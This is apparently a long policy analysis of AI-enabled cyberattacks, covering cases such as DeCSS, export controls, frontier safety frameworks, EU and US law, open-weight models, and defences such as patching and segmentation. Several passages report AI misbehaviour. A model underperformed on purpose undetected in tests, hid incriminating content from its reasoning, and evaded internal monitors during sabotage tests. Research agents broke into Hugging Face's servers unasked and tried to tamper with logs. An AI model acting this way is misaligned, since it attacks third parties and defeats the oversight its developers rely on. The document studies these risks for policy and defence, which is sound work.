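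In the judges' view, the ban targeted only the functional element of DeCSS. It applied because the program could unlock a DVD, regardless of what a reader might learn from the code. They compared it to a ban on skeleton keys, some of which carry a slogan. A ban of this kind must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive means available. A ban on the ideas themselves would have had to meet that stricter standard and serve a compelling interest.

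The judges distinguished functional from informational risk differently from section 1, where an exploit that a person runs is an informational risk. They gave little weight to the user's click because clicking takes no understanding. They also adopted the trial judge's view that once a program for bypassing access controls is in circulation, "it will be used". That assumption is reasonable for DeCSS, which had a fairly user-friendly interface, but less convincing for an exploit that only a skilled operator can use.

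An exploit for the file-exchange program resembles DeCSS, so a law against distributing such exploits might pass the same test. A general-purpose language model resembles it less, because nobody designed the model primarily to break into computers. The model's weights may also count less clearly as speech than source code does, since hardly anyone can learn much by reading them, although researchers who study weights would probably disagree. The judges deliberately ruled narrowly, so the decision doesn't settle either question.

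The order also did little to reduce the supply of DeCSS. Hundreds of websites had begun posting the program before the studios sued, and it was still widely available when the appeals court ruled.

### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a non-treaty agreement among more than 40 states to coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Each member puts the shared control list into its own law. In December 2013, the members added controls on "intrusion software", largely because companies were selling spying tools to repressive governments. The term covers software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take or change data, or to make a program follow outside instructions.

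The list controls *software* for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and *technology* for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The software control therefore covers an attacker's control console, while the technology control covers know-how for writing the program that runs on the victim's machine.

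Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. To report a flaw in a foreign company's product, a researcher may have to send the company an explanation and a working demonstration, which could count as an export of controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Companies expected to need licences even to discuss exploits with their own staff abroad. The same year, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications.

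The United States dropped its proposal and went back to the other members. In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. They also narrowed the control on software for operating intrusion software to "command and control", but kept the controls on software that generates or delivers it. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the first list, with a licence exception for most security work. The main correction was to consider why someone shares information as well as what it contains.

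ARTEX, the attack framework from section 4, arguably fits the Wassenaar list's description of software that controls and delivers intrusion software. But the list exempts software in the public domain, and the developer of ARTEX had published it on GitHub. The developer also apparently worked in China, which isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Hosted models are hard to control for another reason: a foreign customer who sends prompts to an American server receives neither the model nor its weights.

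In January 2025, the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights. The Commerce Department announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

### What developers' capability levels measure

Most limits on releasing powerful models have come from their developers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cyber capabilities. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, because it could cause severe harm before anyone outside the company has access. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

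Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google's is its Frontier Safety Framework. The table paraphrases the cyber conditions in all three. The date of each version matters because Google changed its levels between versions and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| Level | Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Mainly autonomous action, though help to people could count |
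| OpenAI, Critical: exploits | Finds zero-days and develops working exploits, of all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention | Autonomous work, even if a person then uses the exploit |
| OpenAI, Critical: attacks | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Autonomous action |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Both |
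| Google, May 2024: autonomy | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security | Autonomous action |
| Google, May 2024: enablement | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Help to people |
| Google, September 2025: uplift | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help to attackers, whether by advice or by action |

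In 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no fixed safeguards for it. In practice, Anthropic has controlled cyber misuse through the classifiers and verified access described in section 6.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the High level requires automation, although AI might help human attackers enormously before it automates their work. The worry is reasonable, but the definition may be broader than the critique allows. It covers models that remove bottlenecks, and automation is one way to do that, so a model that only makes people much faster might qualify. Still, every example OpenAI gives involves automation, and a company under commercial pressure could read the definition narrowly.

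For a while from February 2025, Google used a neater measure, defining uplift as a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost of a high-impact attack. This single test covers both informational and functional risk, because an attacker's costs can fall whether he learns from the model or uses it to do the work. The measure also corresponds to the cost of an attempt in section 2's calculation, which determines how many targets are worth attacking. Its drawback is that someone has to estimate what an attack costs with and without the model.

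All of these levels describe what a model can do, not whether it tends to attack things nobody asked it to attack, which was the problem at Hugging Face. They also depend on the model doing its best in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection in adversarial tests, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra does this unprompted, but the result shows that a low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one.

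### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later.

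The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI had not specified them when it wrote the framework in 2025, so it had to develop them while the model was on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the meantime the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run for longer, and isolated its research systems more strictly. Some work on Astra continued under the new controls.

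Whether this was a halt depends on when the new standards became good enough, and OpenAI decided that. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. No outsider has to agree. The announcement that Astra might be Critical came 27 days before Astra's release. That is a short time to write a standard, meet it and test the result, though it doesn't prove the safeguards were inadequate.

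OpenAI separated access to the model from access to its most dangerous functions. Ordinary customers received a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to give verified defenders the same access. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, with failures down from 41% to 8.5%, but the remaining failures are still a problem if an attacker can keep trying.

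The company also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever customers let it use tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a false alarm can interrupt long-running tasks, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT or Codex users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

The monitoring may not catch everything. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, so the safety of the release depends heavily on alignment tests, which can give conflicting results, as section 5 describes.

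Even so, a developer can correct a restricted release. If OpenAI discovers that attackers can bypass the model's refusals, it can tighten them for every user or withdraw the model.

OpenAI has since made further decisions of this kind. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to selected customers in the strictest tier of its security programme. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Restricting the release makes sense because attackers would want those exploits as much as defenders would, but it also determines which defenders can use the model to look for the remaining flaws.

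OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it reaches customers. The company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra and decided to train frontier models without live internet access. Release decisions alone would have come too late for Hugging Face, because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

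Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. A company can quickly improve a voluntary rule, but it can also loosen one without outside approval.

### What the EU and US states require

The EU's AI Act gives some of these promises legal force. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always consider.

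These duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

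The Commission still has to decide how much testing it can fairly require. EU law requires a measure to be proportionate, which means that it works, that no equally effective measure is less burdensome, and that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) applied this standard in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* to tests of whether a malicious person could use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Several of them work at the Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

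"Functional and Informational Risk from AI in Cyber Operations" compares three sets of tests. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the code that contains the flaw, so a model's failure is reassuring, although success proves little. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most to run. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the other two only if the results suggest a higher risk.

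This would save the makers of weak models a good deal of money, but it would save little on a model like Astra, which would presumably pass the screening at once. Mougan and colleagues also say that a test should be able to detect changes in a model's performance, which a test that every new model passes can't do. AISI has already run short of tasks that are hard enough. The example Mougan and colleagues give involves a malicious user, so it doesn't cover an agent that attacks a third party without being asked. A regulator would need a different test for that, such as AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks.

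The AI Act also has a gap because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model on the market. Signatories to the code of practice are expected to consider risks during development, but a research model that never reaches the market may fall outside the binding duties, even if it breaks into another company's servers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers a developer's internal use. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and imposes its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

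Its definition of catastrophic risk nearly matches the distinction between informational and functional risk. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, it covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance", but for cyberattacks, it covers a model that acts with no meaningful human oversight. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that teaches a criminal to attack a hospital therefore doesn't meet the cyber part of the definition, and an operation that a person directs closely might not either.

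Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either. It also counts a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attempts to tamper with logs might meet that condition, but a company could dispute whether almost any of its terms apply.

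New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but generally requires reports within 72 hours. Both laws mostly require companies to put their own rules in writing and follow them, so how strict the laws are depends on the rules each company chooses. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

### Who is responsible for the break-in?

Computer-crime law applies to the act, whatever tool the intruder uses. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar offence. Both offences depend on whether the person had permission, as does the corrected definition in section 1. Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers can't escape liability just because the agent chose the commands.

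These laws work less well when nobody intended a break-in, which leaves a significant gap for functional risk. At Hugging Face, agents accessed the servers without permission, but no one at OpenAI had asked them to. A developer who runs such agents after earlier warnings is arguably reckless. Under the American law, recklessness can matter to the damage an intruder causes, but the access itself still has to be intentional. A civil claim for negligence therefore seems more promising than a prosecution.

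Deliberate attackers are often beyond the reach of the law as well. The people who ran the Vapor Panda campaign can ignore an American indictment if they avoid countries that would arrest them.

### Models that nobody can recall

All of these controls are harder to apply to open-weight models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of every copy. The critique of OpenAI's framework describes a company's ability to withdraw a hosted model after clear misuse as somewhat reassuring, but withdrawal doesn't work once the weights are public. The European Commission can order a recall, but the provider cannot retrieve the copies.

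In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, an open model as capable as Astra would appear between January and April 2027. AISI also estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.8 over the lag.

The estimate is rough because the lag varies with the task. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated intrusion, which suggests that open models may be further behind on whole attacks than on single steps. The lag could shrink if developers train open models on the answers of closed ones, a practice called distillation. OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts to distill its models. Wide access to a closed model could therefore speed up the development of open competitors.

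When several developers can publish similar models, the least cautious one largely determines when the capability becomes public. In a hypothetical case, three developers match the leading closed model after four, five and seven months, and each would normally publish its weights immediately. If only the fastest holds back, the public gets the capability one month later. If the two fastest hold back, the delay is three months. A national restriction on open release may therefore achieve little when the strongest open models come from other countries. Several of the strongest come from China.

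The EU's AI Act goes further than most rules on model releases. It exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, whose providers must still evaluate them and reduce the risks. These duties could stop or delay a release in Europe, but someone there could still download a copy that a company had published elsewhere.

Publishing weights can help defenders. A hospital can use an open model to examine its network without sending patients' data or details of unfixed flaws to another company. Its security staff don't need to apply for access or worry that a filter will interrupt them during an attack. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without safeguards.

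Open models also help researchers, who can study how a model works internally, test whether its safeguards survive further training, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. With a closed model, they depend on a company that may change it or refuse access. Restrictions on open release would also limit a very useful security tool to a few companies and the customers they approve.

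However, a developer cannot undo the release of an open model. If the model turns out to be good at taking over hospital networks, the developer can publish a warning but cannot disable the model. ARTEX spread for weeks after its developer withdrew it, and a copied model would be just as hard to remove. The popularity of DeepSeek's models among ARTEX users shows that attackers like open models.

That doesn't show how many attacks would have been impossible without open weights. Attackers also used Claude, a closed model, in GTG-1002, and they can buy stolen access to closed models. The added risk of publishing a model is the difference between what attackers can do with it and what they can already do. If the model is only as capable as others in circulation, the added risk is probably small, while defenders and researchers still benefit.

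The argument for waiting is much stronger when an open model would be the first at a new level of ability. A developer that waits six months can still publish the weights, which cannot be taken back once they are released. A delay also gives defenders with early access time to fix flaws. I therefore favour testing and a delay for the first such release over a general ban on open models, although the delay only helps if other capable developers also wait.

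Governments can also regulate the companies that run open models for other people. Large models need expensive hardware, so many users rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor requests and close accounts much as OpenAI can. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to impose security duties on these hosts as well as on developers, businesses that build on the models, and users. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, because the duties would raise the costs of competitors that offer cheap open models. OpenAI says its own monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and a host with thin profit margins is unlikely to spend that much voluntarily.

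Rules for hosts would probably affect small criminal groups more than states, because a group that can afford its own hardware doesn't need a host. Vapor Panda may have run some of its models on its own hardware.

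## Which defences have been proposed, and can they keep pace?

Providers and hosts cannot stop attackers who run open models on their own hardware. But the people who write, maintain and use the targeted software can make attacks harder by removing flaws before release, searching older software for flaws before attackers have equally good models, installing fixes sooner, and restricting what an intruder can do inside a network. AI speeds up some of these tasks much more than others.

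### Automatic repair

A flaw that a developer fixes before release never becomes a zero-day or an n-day. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how much of this work AI could do in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted, then wrote fixes without human help. The systems combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it crashes. A fix counted only if it removed the flaw and left the program working.

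DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. The cost is tiny for professional security work, but it excludes the time maintainers had to spend reviewing the patches for real flaws. Planted flaws are also easier to score, because the organisers know the answer. A fix for a real flaw can pass every available test and still leave another route to the same weakness, or break something that no test covers.

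Large developers have since built similar tools. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that human researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it. OpenAI's Aardvark, announced the same month, also proposes patches for a person to check. These tools draft fixes automatically, but someone who knows the program still has to accept them.

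### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and did not sell it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later.

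Companies with their own engineers did well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that within about a month Cloudflare, whose network protects many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Open-source projects have had more trouble, because many depend on a few volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded Anthropic's figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones for 2 November. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

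| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

In those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, the reported flaws would take almost four years to fix even if Anthropic stopped looking. Some of them are minor, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic. In May, serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the 75 that had been patched, out of 530 reported.

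*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, gives a much bleaker count of 217 fixes from 37,966 findings. Those findings seem to be what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, a category that includes every crash or suspected flaw, counted before anyone checks it. Most candidates have never reached a maintainer who could fix them.

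The figure of 217 fixes is probably too low. It counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, but VulnCheck itself traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, and vendors usually publish a CVE together with a fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists another 4,866 entries as reported to maintainers. Adding the 217 gives 5,083, four short of the 5,087 in the table, so both counts seem to cover the same reports, and the ledger may just lag behind the fixes. VulnCheck's main complaint still holds after the correction, since 629 fixes is few for seven months.

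VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, and doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic implied. That is about twice the rate that Google found for all flaws disclosed in 2026, though the two organisations keep different lists and two cases are too few for a reliable comparison. The figure therefore doesn't show that attackers find these flaws less useful than others.

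The backlog exists because people do the slow parts of the work. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher normally confirms a flaw before the company reports it. Anthropic adds a candidate patch if it has one, and tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down. By 8 October, the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000.

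Anthropic's response was OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic but moves the work to maintainers, who have even less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He had rejected 19 of the 25 he had decided on, classed the other six as low-severity flaws, and was still undecided on nine. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of findings are real, but that rate covers only findings that security firms have reviewed, and curl is an unusually well-examined project. The maintainer of an ordinary library therefore can't use either figure to predict how many reports will be worth reading.

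Anthropic's opening budget had the same imbalance, with up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can also pay for drafting fixes, but not for volunteers' time.

The delay matters because the head start is temporary. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for open models applied to Mythos Preview, an open model with similar skills would have appeared between August and November 2026. On 2 November, 88% of the reported flaws still had no known patch.

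### From a PHP flaw to an installed fix

The two PHP flaws of October 2026, nicknamed PHP2Shell, show how the time is spent. PHP is a programming language used by around 70% of websites, and the flaws could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. The table draws on The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) and *PHP2Shell* by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic.

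| Stage | What happened | What AI contributed | Where people set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers knew some of the weaknesses in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit; the security firm Calif built exploits in early August 2026 | A great deal | Calif's experts still had to guide the work |
| Verification | OpenAI and the security company Wiz found the flaws independently | A great deal | Researchers had to show that the exploits worked on real websites' software |
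| Fix | PHP's developers prepared corrected releases of four versions | Wiz used AI to test patches | The developers had to accept the changes |
| Release | 21 October, about eleven weeks after the first exploits | Probably little | Researchers, PHP's developers and about ten companies had to coordinate |
| Installation | Began on 21 October | Probably little | Each owner has to update, and PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix |

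AI made the biggest difference at the start, when it turned a weakness that people had set aside into a working exploit. It was much less help to the owner of a small online shop who had to install the fix. Even fully updating a server did not completely solve the problem, because two days later PHP's developers announced a related flaw that the new releases did not correct.

Coordination also created many chances for a leak. According to Fastly's timeline, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate on 20 October, and PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. That evening, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. About eight hours later, a tool named after the flaws began scanning websites. If each organisation that knew a secret had an independent 2% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be 18% with ten organisations and 64% with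 fifty. The companies that could protect the most customers are worth telling early, but each additional organisation told raises the risk for everybody.

A fix can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the program before and after the change, as the PaperCut attacker and exploit_agent did. Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, published versions containing the PHP fix more than six hours before the official release. Delaying the fix doesn't solve this, because it leaves every server exposed to anyone who already knows about the flaw. Amazon's decoy systems had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October.

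A better defence is temporary protection that reveals less. Cloudflare switched on filters against the exploits about nine hours before the public announcement, including for customers on free plans. Such filters give website owners time to install the fix, but they protect only websites whose traffic passes through them.

According to Help Net Security, AI wrote the hundreds of non-working exploits that followed, and these were especially hard to check. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* explains that an exploit built for one server rarely works on the next, because memory is arranged differently, so a tester who sees an exploit fail can't tell whether it is fake or was written for another server. If each of 300 exploits took two hours to check, one person would need 15 working weeks. Fakes waste attackers' time too, but attackers can simply ignore a doubtful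 exploit, while a defender who ignores a real one may lose control of the server.

The number of attempted attacks was also a poor guide to the damage. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and millions soon afterwards, but Fastly found that about a third of the traffic from tools named after the flaws was labelled defensive by its senders. By 24 October, the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack. Two days later, the company Dream Research reported that attackers had taken over 24 firewalls whose management pages ran on PHP. Many of the owners probably didn't think of their firewalls as PHP servers.

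Hacktron also tested how quickly models could adapt the exploit to a new server. Frontier models did it in hours, while the open models Hacktron tested failed. The defenders' head start therefore still gave them some advantage, at least on this task.

Faster patching is the obvious remedy for the slow final stage. In CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, an FBI official says that the speed of discovery is forcing organisations to patch more often, and techAU's *Anthropic advises software developers to shorten patch cycles* (2026) reports that Anthropic also recommends faster patching. Automatic updates suit a laptop or a small website, but a hospital that runs old equipment has to check that an update won't stop the equipment working, and may have no update to install. AI could help to test updates before installation, as Wiz did with the PHP patches, but that doesn't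 help if the maker no longer supports the software.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Some attackers will get in anyway, often by using a stolen password, which a patch would not block. The government advice of autumn 2026 therefore concentrates on making a break-in less useful. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defence, recommends putting fewer systems on the internet and securing them better, patching promptly, using logins that resist phishing, applying least privilege, and segmenting networks, which means dividing them into parts with controlled connections between them. CISA advises organisations to use these measures together because none is enough alone.

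According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), the FBI gave similar advice on 13 November. It told organisations to list every application they expose to the internet, allow cloud administration only from trusted networks, look for exposed secrets, and limit how many requests an application accepts. Mandiant had published guidance two weeks earlier in Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). According to @IT's summary, that guidance also recommends credentials that expire quickly and limits on how many messages a business application can send.

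In a joint statement, the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, admit that little of their advice is new, but say it is more urgent because assumptions about risk "can become outdated in months, not years". They also recommend using AI to find flaws earlier, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to become the best defence eventually, but tells organisations to get the basics right first.

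The attacks in section 4 suggest what basic defences would achieve. The Greek mail server accepted authentication keys from a 2022 copy of its directory, so replacing the keys regularly would have closed that route. The ConnectWise backup application had broad access to each customer's files, and narrower permissions would have made the stolen credential less useful. A limit on outgoing messages would have stopped an agent from emailing 1,300 employees. Segmentation matters most after the first machine is compromised. In a network of 1,000 machines that can all connect to one another, an intruder on one can try the other 999. Dividing the network into ten separate segments of 100 would limit the intruder to 99 before they had to get through a controlled connection.

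Expiring credentials help only if they expire quickly. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”* (2026) reports a case, described by Microsoft, in which attackers stole data from a cloud key store five minutes after they began searching public code for credentials. At that speed, a credential that expired after an hour would still have worked.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, goes further and advises organisations to remove whatever they can't justify keeping, from old plugins to connections with suppliers. His reason, given in section 2, is that agents make even obscure systems worth attacking. The advice is easy to apply to a forgotten website, but much harder to apply to an old system that one department still needs.

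### Detecting an attack that moves too fast

Current agents are noisy, which gives defenders something to look for. Microsoft considers bursts of activity at machine speed the most reliable sign of ARTEX. The FBI also advises watching for unexpected privilege changes and large data transfers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

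An attacker can avoid the speed alarm by slowing the agent down. That would still help the defender, because an agent running 40 commands an hour gives an analyst about as much time to respond as a human intruder would. The slowdown helps less when the attacker has many victims, since the attacker can run a hundred slow agents at once.

Decoys don't depend on speed. A defender can leave a fake password or server where no employee has reason to go, so almost any use of it suggests an intruder. The British agency adds that decoys use up an agent's time and its limited number of attempts. Microsoft describes "fake wins", false evidence of success that leads an agent to stop. Decoys work well against agents that try everything they find, but an operator who already knows which server he wants may never touch one.

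Detection helps only if someone acts on it in time. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to take an important system offline can take an hour. Security companies propose letting software respond without waiting for that decision. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* claims that defenders need AI agents to counter attackers' AI agents. The company sells such products, but some intrusions do move too fast for a decision that takes an hour.

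The danger is a wrong shutdown. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the loss that an immediate shutdown would prevent, and D the cost of shutting down by mistake. Shutting down is worthwhile on average when pL > (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > D/(D + L). Suppose that disconnecting an office laptop by mistake costs $300, and disconnecting it in time saves $30,000. Software should then act on any alert with more than a 1% chance of being right. If a mistaken shutdown of a hospital's records costs $1 million and a correct one saves $4 million, the alert needs to be at least 20% likely. (These figures are invented, and no sum of money fully captures a delayed operation.)

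Software can disconnect a laptop or suspend a login at once, because a person can quickly reverse a mistake. For a hospital's records system, it could block new connections and large transfers while someone decides whether to shut the system down. An attacker who learns what triggers these responses may set them off on purpose, so that the hospital's own defences disrupt its work.

People also order disruptive shutdowns as a precaution. After the PHP announcement, Britain took 32 government services offline, largely so staff could install updates. That may have been the right choice, but operators would soon revoke an automated system's permission to act if it did the same every week.

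A defensive agent also needs wide access to be useful, which makes it a valuable target. Help Net Security reports that Google counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, and that half of those disclosed in 2026 were in frameworks that coordinate agents. Attackers had exploited only a handful, but an organisation that gives such a framework the power to close every account must defend that framework too.

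Speed can also conflict with investigation. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI wants victims to preserve logs and other evidence before they cancel stolen credentials, but without delaying emergency containment. Software can continuously copy the logs to a place the intruder can't reach, so that responders don't have to delay containment to save them.

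### Who gains more from AI?

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can read their own code, decide how their networks are laid out, and fix a flaw once for every user. Attackers choose whom to attack and when, and they need only one unpatched machine. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews the literature on these advantages and collects nine arguments for each side.

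Two of these arguments can both be true, although they seem to conflict: attackers need only one success, and attackers must get past every defence. Suppose an organisation has four independent layers of defence and an agent gets past each one 30% of the time. Its chance of getting past all four is about 0.8%. If it tries 100 such organisations, the chance that it breaches at least one is 56%. Adding a fifth layer like the others cuts this to 22%, but trying 500 organisations raises it to 70%. The ability to make many attempts therefore helps an attacker who will accept any victim much more than one targeting a particular ministry.

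In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an article on the website Lawfare, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that automation matters least against high-value targets. In his account, current models are better at detection, which defenders depend on, than at deception, which attackers depend on. Large organisations also have more data to analyse and more money for AI defences. He expects conflict between states to become less intense, while crime and authoritarian repression get "a major boost" and poorly defended organisations suffer most.

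Maschmeyer tests this against several cases. GTG-1002 failed against most of its targets and relied on known tools. In another case, a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to take 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government, but needed more than 1,000 prompts. Human hackers had taken more than 15 times as much from the same government a month earlier. He concludes that AI makes attackers more efficient without making them more effective.

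Other evidence from 2026 supports his view on crime. South Korean police, for example, arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. GPT-6 Astra's flat evasion scores in Irregular's tests also fit his claim that models struggle with deception.

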